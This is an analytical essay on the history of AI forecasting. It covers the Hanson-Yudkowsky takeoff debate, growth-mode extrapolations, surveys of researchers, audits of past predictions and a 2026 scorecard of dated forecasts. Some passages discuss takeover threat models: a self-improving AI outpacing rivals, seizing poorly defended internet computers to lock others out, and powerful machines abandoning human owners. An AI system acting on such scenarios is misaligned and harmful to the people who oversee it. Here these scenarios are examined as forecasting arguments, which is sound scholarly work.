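Hanson based his own forecast on economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998; revised 2000) used estimates of world production going back two million years. Hanson found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, fit these estimates well. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains before people existed.

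| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

If another mode follows and the speed-up is similar, its doubling time comes from dividing 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by the earlier ratios:

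329 weeks ÷ 246 ≈ 1.3 weeks

329 weeks ÷ 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision is misleading because it comes from only three ratios, one of which compares the size of brains with the size of an economy. The 6.3-year doubling time also comes from the fitted curve, not from observation. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years, which Hanson explained by arguing that the change from farming to industry was still only half complete. His data for the time before 10,000 BC consisted of two population estimates.

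A plain sum of four exponentials fit the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it put the next doubling time anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. Across the two curves, the estimates range from 1.3 weeks to 4 years, a factor of 160. Hanson preferred the curve with three modes, but it did worse when he used data up to 1900 to test how well each curve predicted twentieth-century growth. The economy grew 37-fold in that century, while the sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred curve predicted 22-fold.

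Hanson's dates also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message, he suggested that a faster growth mode might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, a paper published the same month, he used a model of investment instead and put the change roughly a century and a half away.

Ten years later he presented the forecast to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He now used the observed doubling time of 15 years and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, and wrote that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month". These figures actually give a longer range:

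15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 3 weeks

15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months

The published range is closer to what the older figure of 6.3 years would give. Hanson noted that the industrial economy had already doubled ten times, compared with nine for hunting and seven for farming, so a new mode of growth seemed overdue. If industry lasted for as many doublings as the growth of brains, the new mode would arrive by around 2075.

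The IEEE Spectrum article also gives a reason for such a jump. Improving one part of an economy helps less and less, because the other parts hold it back. Even very advanced nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of equipment for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of American output. By contrast, about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so machines that could do most human work would remove the main shortage in the economy. Factories could produce these machine workers faster than parents can raise children, the machines would get cheaper as computers did, and a larger economy would spend more on improving computers.

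This argument requires machines that can do nearly everything, but they need not be more intelligent than people, so it avoids much of the uncertainty in Good's intelligence explosion. As long as people still have to do some essential tasks, automating the rest makes those tasks more valuable, and human wages can rise. Hanson expected wages to collapse only once machines could do almost every job, and he thought uploads would reach that point abruptly because they would have roughly the same abilities as people.

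### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, argued about how AI would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.) The two men agreed that machine intelligence would probably come within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should work on making it friendly. Hanson thought uploads would probably come first, in about two to six decades. Yudkowsky thought programmers would create machine intelligence before then.

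Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single AI that people had programmed directly might go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would differ from earlier sources of progress because it would improve the thing that made the improvements. Natural selection produced better animals, but the animals hardly ever changed how natural selection worked. People invented writing and science, and each discovery made others easier, but they were still thinking with the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky expected the AI's progress either to stall or to speed up sharply, depending on whether the AI was above a certain threshold.

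A simple sum shows why there might be a threshold. Suppose each improvement enables the AI to make k more of the same size. The total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + ...

If k is 0.5, the total is 2, and if k is 0.9, it is 10. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. So a small change in the AI's ability could turn a slight gain into an explosion. Yudkowsky could not measure k, but he argued that improvement would not become too difficult because evolution had produced human brains without needing exponentially more time for each step. This one case supports his view, but natural selection working on brains may be weak evidence of how hard it is to improve software.

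Hanson replied by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools to help it make better tools, keeps them secret, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team improve its own tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of almost everyone else. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

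Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He argued that the tools helped Engelbart's engineers but did not give them better brains, and that the engineers still had to do the inventing. This is a fair answer, because a tool that replaces the inventor might behave very differently from one that assists him. But Engelbart's example counts against the idea that a few brilliant insights are enough.

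Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should follow inventions such as writing and science. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Yudkowsky answered that farming had not occurred to him when he listed the major innovations, and that Hanson was reading too much into his account. Hanson then asked why such changes should speed up growth in the future if they had not caused the earlier jumps.

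Yudkowsky also had a good objection to Hanson's method. Every growth curve in the historical record came from people whose brains ran at the same speed. If minds that think a million times faster take over the research, the cause of the trend changes, and there is no reason to expect the old curve to continue. Yudkowsky admitted that his own reasoning supported only loose conclusions, such as that progress ought to speed up. Hanson thought there was a 25% to 50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue, so his estimate of less than 1% for a sudden takeover must have come mainly from his view of how inventions spread.

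### How far one project could get ahead

Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead grows if success depends on a few crucial choices or if earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks if competitors copy each other, use common standards or buy parts from one another. He thought information had become much easier to copy since the early history of life, when one form eliminated all the others, and he considered this a good sign. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added how quickly a competitor can turn its output into further improvement. He also pointed out that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then keep rivals out of them.

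The size of the lead depends on how long rivals take to catch up with what the leader can do now, and on how fast the leader is improving:

lead = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

With rivals six months behind, this gives:

abilities double every year: 1.4 times

abilities double every month: 64 times

abilities double every two weeks: about 8,000 times

Two weeks is close to the doubling time Hanson had forecast for the whole economy. At that speed, projects would have to copy each other's work much faster too, or one could pull far ahead. Uploads might well copy faster than people do, so his position is consistent, but it depends on firms being unable to keep secrets for more than a few weeks.

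The terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff obscure part of this disagreement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay that looks back at the debate, describes Hanson as expecting "a gradual affair" like the agricultural or industrial revolution. But the pace he had described in the IEEE Spectrum article is not one most people would call gradual. He wrote that if the next change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy might be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. He differed from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting the growth to be spread across the economy.

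One reader of Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* raised a different objection. As an AI improves itself, it also becomes more complicated, perhaps faster than it gets better at understanding itself. It might still be able to build a better successor, but it would then have to worry about whether the successor was friendly, just as people do. The reader also thought Yudkowsky overestimated how much an AI would learn by thinking rather than by experiment. The need for experiments is a good reason to expect a slower takeoff, since they take time even for a fast mind, though the delay would be short for anything the AI could test on a computer.

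### Secure property or correct goals

Hanson and Yudkowsky gave different advice because their forecasts differed. Hanson expected many firms to build machine minds, with none getting far ahead. The machines would then need contracts and courts to deal with each other, and people could live on investments that the same courts protected. He therefore wanted enforceable loans, widely spread ownership and uploads who were part of ordinary society. Yudkowsky thought one machine could get far ahead of the whole world, in which case no court could enforce anything against it, so he wanted its designers to get its goals right before they first ran it.

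Hanson and Yudkowsky used the word "unfriendly" differently. Hanson at first wrote as if an "unfriendly" innovation were one that let a single competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe a machine's goals and behaviour. In his sense, a mind far more powerful than any other could be friendly if it did not kill people or order them about.

The property rights Hanson relied on would not protect anyone from the all-powerful machine with the wrong goals that Yudkowsky feared. Yudkowsky's remedy was careful design by one team, which would not help much if, as Hanson expected, thousands of firms were selling machines with their own goals and the most profitable ones multiplied.

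Hanson's remedy faces a problem even in the future he predicted. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he predicted that fast machine minds would push aside slow human committees and regulators, so machines would end up enforcing the law. They would have good reasons to keep property law for their own business, but less reason to keep paying a small group of idle human owners, especially if most machines earned barely enough to cover the rent. Hanson thought that even a small part of the new wealth would keep people comfortable, which implies that the machines could afford to support them but not that they would.

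Hanson remained unworried about a sudden takeover. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and had other uses for the money. This makes sense if trouble develops slowly and in public, but if Yudkowsky was right about a fast takeoff, the information would come too late to use.

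### Evidence from 2026

By 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, so people could begin to check whether it sped the research up. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had expected this kind of AI. Researchers had trained large neural networks, without copying a brain or writing out a mind by hand, and Yudkowsky said that these systems had become capable faster and earlier than in the scenario he had defended against Hanson.

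Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to a report covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

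This is one company's account of itself, but it fits Hanson's point that improving one part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. If writing code takes 40% of a research project's time and AI does it instantly, the project goes only 1.7 times faster, because the other 60% takes as long as before. The report is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, though, because he expected little to happen below the threshold. Hanson also expected the large jump in growth to come only after machines could do nearly all the work.

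The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). His remark bears on whether the feedback in Yudkowsky's argument exists, but it is an executive's judgement rather than a measurement and does not show how strong the feedback is. It may also be compatible with the October report, because AI could be contributing a great deal while other sources of progress become harder to find, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

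Measurements from OpenAI give a clearer sign of acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

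METR's calculation bears on the pace of progress, which Yudkowsky expected to rise once AI took over the research. It does not establish that AI caused the change, since better ideas from people or more computing power could also lower the loss. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but that possibility does not explain the fall METR measured. Loss falling seven times faster also does not necessarily mean that a model's abilities grow seven times faster.

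The evidence so far favours Hanson on whether one project can leave the others behind. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had leading models, and the best downloadable models were only some months behind. The companies also had stronger unreleased models, so the true gap was probably wider. A lead of a few months is modest when abilities double every year, but it would be enormous if they ever doubled as fast as Hanson expected the economy to.

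## What sceptics, critics and AI researchers said of these forecasts

Hanson doubted that one machine would take over the world, but he expected machine minds to transform the economy. Other critics thought nobody had given a good reason to expect such machines soon, if ever. Some disputed the claim that fast computers would lead to intelligent programs. Others asked AI researchers what they believed, or compared the new forecasts with old ones.

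### Lanier on bad software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, did not dispute the hardware forecasts. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he expected that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he wrote that programs hardly improved as computers did, and called this the "Great Shame of computer science".

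Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 this took about an hour. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop, and had to leave the program running overnight. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the amount of data. Suppose, for illustration, that computers double in speed every 18 months, that people store 100 times as much data after ten years, and that the work grows with the square of the data:

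speed after ten years: 2^(120 ÷ 18) ≈ 100 times

work: 100² = 10,000 times

time needed: 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 times as long

Bottlenecks make this worse. Disk capacity, for example, had grown faster than the speed of the connections through which computers read the disks. Software also "breaks before it bends", as Lanier put it, and large programs fill up with old code that every new part has to work with. Faster chips add to the problem because companies rush out new versions of software to use them.

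Lanier thought it crucial to know whether programmers were to blame for mediocre software or whether the problem was inherent in software. He suspected it was inherent, because evolution seems to have a similar problem. Germs adapt quickly to a new antibiotic but would take very long to evolve into owls. In every case he knew, the parts of a system that could change fast could not change much. He therefore doubted that a neural network would grow with Moore's law until it had a flash of insight and rewrote its own operating system. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would eventually be occupied with maintaining computers.

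Vinge had made a similar point two years earlier with his half-joking formula, but Lanier explained what might cause the problem. His explanation doesn't show that intelligence is one of the tasks whose resource requirements become unmanageable, and there is some evidence that it isn't. Kurzweil (2001) pointed out in *One Half of an Argument* that the brain works in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits.

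Kurzweil thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to underestimate their whole field. He invited Lanier to try real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs were slow because users kept demanding more from them. In 1985, speech-recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000, and by 2001 a much better program with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50.

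He did concede that programmers' productivity was growing more slowly than hardware. He estimated that it doubled about every six years, compared with about one year for computing power per dollar. From 2001 to 2029, the date of his main forecast, those rates give:

hardware: 2^28 ≈ 270 million times

programmers' productivity: 2^(28 ÷ 6) ≈ 25 times

Lanier could have accepted both figures and kept his argument, so Kurzweil needed another source of software. He expected researchers to copy the brain's methods and to use self-organising techniques such as neural networks, which can become more complex without becoming as brittle as hand-written programs. This was his best answer, since nearly all of Lanier's examples were hand-written programs.

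Lanier also objected to the Turing test, on which Kurzweil had based his 2029 forecast. He argued that if a judge cannot tell a machine from a person, the machine may have become cleverer or the person may have become more stupid. He thought people were already making themselves more stupid, as when Americans borrowed money they did not need so that simple credit-rating programs would score them well. Strict judges and long conversations would reduce this problem, but the result would still depend partly on the judges.

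### Aaronson on not knowing how far away the goal is

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson liked Kurzweil's goals. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he wrote that he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that ended disease and death. He also thought a singularity was compatible with the known laws of physics, but he was not at all convinced that it would come by 2045, or even by 2300. If forced to guess, he would have put human-level AI many centuries or millennia away.

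Aaronson's main reason came from his own field, where people often know exactly what would count as a solution to a problem but have no idea how to find one. They learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first, and Aaronson thought AI had many such questions. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but their greatest predecessors could not have said anything very useful about how long it would take.

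Aaronson had also done some AI research, programming a team of football-playing robots at Cornell. He learned a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. He saw exciting progress in AI but objected to the idea that a field must either be failing or be on course to reach its final goal within a lifetime. Kurzweil saw exponential growth everywhere, but Aaronson noticed that progress in transport and energy seemed to have slowed.

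Aaronson took a more general warning from the Doomsday Argument, which treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If about 100 billion people have been born so far and 100 trillion eventually will be, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in a thousand. Someone who finds that too unlikely should suspect that the total will be smaller. Aaronson knew the rebuttals and used the argument only as a check on optimism. The argument is about how long humanity will last and has little bearing on how difficult AI is.

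Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight had looked fifty years off or impossible when it was a century away, and still looked that way when it was five years away. This is a good reply to Aaronson's guess, because if nobody can tell how far away AI is, it might be close. But it undermines Kurzweil's date just as much, and Yudkowsky said so, writing that Moore's law was useless for predicting AI.

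However, Aaronson's decision to work on other things did not depend much on his guess. He thought there was little worth saying about the singularity yet, that other people were already saying it well, and that a few specialists were enough, as they were for asteroid collisions.

He also rejected Vinge's claim that people could no more understand superhuman minds than dogs can understand people. Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can simulate any other, though perhaps more slowly, so people could in principle follow the new history in "extreme slow motion". That may not help much, because a person would need about 27 years to follow one day's thought by a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one.

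### The AAAI panel

Lanier and Aaronson gave only their own views, but in 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired the panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun.

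The panel split into three groups, which dealt with long-term fears about control, nearer problems, and ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and phone, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) only partly welcomed the comparison. The biologists had recently paused some of their research because it was moving so fast, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

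The panel reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and was sceptical overall. It was equally sceptical about a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The group responsible for these questions wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists were comfortable, and direct attention to more immediate problems.

Even so, the panel recommended much research that would be useful if those worried about AI were right. Members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable. Some wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were. The group on near-term problems wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties and hand control back to people smoothly. It also warned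 that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to build malicious software that monitored its victims for a long time before acting. The third group discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and how people might react to machines that imitate emotions.

These researchers built AI systems and knew how poorly most worked, so their doubts deserved weight. But the interim report gives no probability and does not identify the step in Good's argument that fails. It also proposes reassuring the public before anyone has done the research that some members thought necessary to judge the risk.

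In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency. Members found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. About five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. The panel also led to a longer-lasting study of AI's effects, according to Horvitz (2014) in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

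### What the first surveys asked

Surveys offered a way to collect opinions from more people, and with numbers attached. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute passed round a questionnaire at its Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers included:

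| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The median for extinction from all causes was 19%. Respondents thought a deadly pandemic much more likely than a deadly AI, but they apparently expected that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. The report does not give the number of respondents. It leaves out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high.

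The next survey, reported in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), covered 21 participants at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like abilities). Six were PhD students, one was a patent attorney, and all but four said they were doing AI research. They gave dates for when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade child, doing Nobel-worthy science, and surpassing people.

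In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at another Oxford conference for *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) and received 35 responses, a rate of about 41%. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

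| Survey and milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford 2011, human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

The ten-year gap between the middle dates may come partly from differences in the questions. Holding a conversation is a narrower task than replacing people at nearly everything, and the AGI-09 group's middle date for Nobel-quality science was 2045. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, some participants also asked what "Turing test" meant, and the organisers told them to imagine an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

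Neither group thought the outcome was sure to be good. Four of the 21 people at AGI-09 put the chance of a bad result for humanity above 60%, whoever built the first machine to pass the test. In Oxford, the split between optimism and pessimism was mostly within individuals, many of whom gave high probabilities to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

The AGI-09 participants also doubted that money would help much. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year in funding, they changed their forecast dates by only a few years, and several thought so much money would slow research down. They expected progress to depend on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. In the Oxford survey, the median estimate of the chance that IBM's Watson would beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month was 64.5%. Watson won, but the result of one quiz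 is very little evidence of anyone's ability to forecast events forty years away.

### Who was in the room

People who think human-level AI is impossible are unlikely to attend a conference about building it, so opinions at other AI meetings can be quite different. Goertzel and colleagues report a 2006 poll at AI@50, a meeting of mostly academic researchers who did not specialise in general AI. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

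That sample was biased too, because researchers who think general AI is hopeless have good reason to work on something narrower. The wording was also much stricter, since a machine could do every job without simulating every aspect of a human mind.

Another selection effect biases public predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people who expect AI in ten years have more reason to write a book about it than people who expect it in a hundred. Record-keeping can add to the bias. When Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, one collection of forecasts counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements from similar people and estimated that such biases shift the median prediction by less than a decade.

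A later poll suggests that a survey of enthusiasts is likely to give both an earlier date for human-level AI and a faster takeoff after it. In results that Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2014, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 among people from AGI conferences and 2050 among a group of highly cited AI authors. The median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI was 90% for the AGI group and 50% for the cited authors, according to results on the website of PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.

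Later surveys were much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts lists the median date from that survey, conducted in 2023, as 2047, close to the answer from 35 people in Oxford. The previous year's survey in the same series had given 2060. A median that moves 13 years in one year records current opinion, which can be poorly founded even when the sample is large.

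### Armstrong and Sotala's audit

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute studied past forecasts using a collection of 257 predictions, going back to 1950, that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

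Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect AI forecasts to be poor before they examined them. Experts do best at repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AI had that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was still unsolved when their paper was written. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. Forecasts based on Moore's law treat AI as grind, usually without showing that it needs no new insight.

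The predictions were scattered, often fifty years apart, but many put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions that the audit classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). A forecast of that length is convenient because it makes the work seem urgent but will probably not be proved wrong until late in the forecaster's career.

Only some of the forecasts from the circle around Vinge and Kurzweil fit this pattern. The midpoint of Vinge's range was 24 years away when he gave it, and in 1999 Yudkowsky expected AI in 21 years if nobody made a special effort. But Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 30 years away when he first published it, and Moravec's date of 2040 was 41 years away.

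Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence against the other predictions than it seems, because any list of failures will consist of fairly short-range forecasts. A prediction made in 1965, for example, could fail by 2012 only if it gave a date within 47 years.

Their other test concerned the "Maes-Garreau law", a suggestion that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the law. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of their data with 65 predictions, also shows almost no correlation between people's ages and how far ahead they placed AI. These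 results are evidence against people timing forecasts to their own deaths, but they do not rule out a looser kind of wishful thinking, since anyone under about fifty who predicts AI in 20 years can expect to live to see it.

### The spreadsheet error

The audit's most quoted conclusion, that experts did no better than anyone else, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The audit had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how someone arrived at a prediction. That label covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and added that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong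 had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' actual occupations:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups did differ, though the numbers are small. AGI researchers' forecasts were much like those of futurists, while other AI researchers were more cautious. In AI Impacts' version, the median date in statements made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The clustering remains among the enthusiasts but is much weaker among everyone else. The audit had therefore not shown experts and amateurs to be alike, but these differences don't show that the cautious experts were more accurate.

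AI Impacts also qualified the common story that early AI researchers all expected quick success. The six predictions in its data from before 1980 gave unusually short timelines. But its *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger survey from 1972 was less optimistic, with answers spread fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

### Gebru and Torres on the ancestry of both camps

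In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that people who promise utopia through AI and people who warn of extinction belong to one tradition. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace this tradition to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

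Gebru and Torres link transhumanism to eugenics partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and later became president of the British Eugenics Society. They also find eugenic attitudes in recent writing. For example, Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks discusses the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children, though he thought genetic engineering would make this irrelevant. Gebru and Torres argue that the tradition ranks people by intelligence and draws money and attention to imagined future beings, while the harms of AI fall on people who are already worse off.

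In a 2023 essay, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, had answered an earlier version of the argument. They compared it to a conspiracy theory because it treats a loose set of quarrelling groups as a single movement, and they pointed to a left-wing tradition of thinking about technology and human improvement. Choosing to take a drug or have an implant is also importantly different from being sterilised by the state, though the difference matters less if competition leaves people little real choice, as Hibbard feared.

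These authors did have social ties to one another. Huxley also connects them historically to eugenics, but that does not show that everyone who later used his word "transhumanism" shared his views.

The soundness of the forecasts can be judged separately from this history. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but their methods still work. Similarly, Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is right. The history is more relevant to the goals, since someone has to decide what counts as an improved human being or a wasted future.

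If ten forecasters from one circle start from the same few estimates and arrive at similar dates, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached those dates independently.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers test a product against a description of its purpose, and nobody can write one for a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with defined purposes. Developers can still test a general system for particular dangerous abilities, but they cannot test every use people will find for it.

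## How the dated forecasts have fared

Enough of these forecasts have reached their dates for a first count. In the table, a forecast counts as missed if its date passed without the event, and as open if its date is still ahead. If a forecast gave a range of years, the last year is treated as its date. The final column shows the status as of December 2026.

| Author | Year | Predicted event | Date | Status |
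|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine ("more probable than not") | By 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Supercomputers at 10^17 ops | 2015–2024 | Reached in 2018 |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Superintelligence (a "case for" it) | By 2033 | Open |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10^14 ops for $1,000 | 2020s | Reached in about 2025 |
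| Moravec | 1999 | First general-purpose robots | By 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human-level robots | By 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Passed in short versions; strict version open |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | AI, without a special effort | 2020 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Superintelligence | 2005 or 2010 | Missed, but these were targets |
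| Joy | 2000 | An intelligent robot is possible | By 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | Supercomputers at 2 × 10^16 ops | By 2010 | Reached in 2013 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2 × 10^16 ops for $1,000 | About 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |
| De Garis | 2005 | War over artilects | Late 21st century | Open |
| Hanson | 2008 | Uploads | 2028–2068 | Open |
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | About 2028 | Open |

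The two forecasts that clearly came true on time were about computer speed. Most forecasts of what machines would be able to do are for dates that have not yet arrived.

### Computing power

Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s. Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 1998 is about $2,000 now, which was the launch price of Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025. The card's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Scientific programs usually need 32 or 64 bits, but a trained neural network can often run on 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values.

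| Number format | Card's rated speed | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Compared with Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.05 × 10^14 | Equal | 190 times too slow |
| 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 17 times faster | 12 times too slow |

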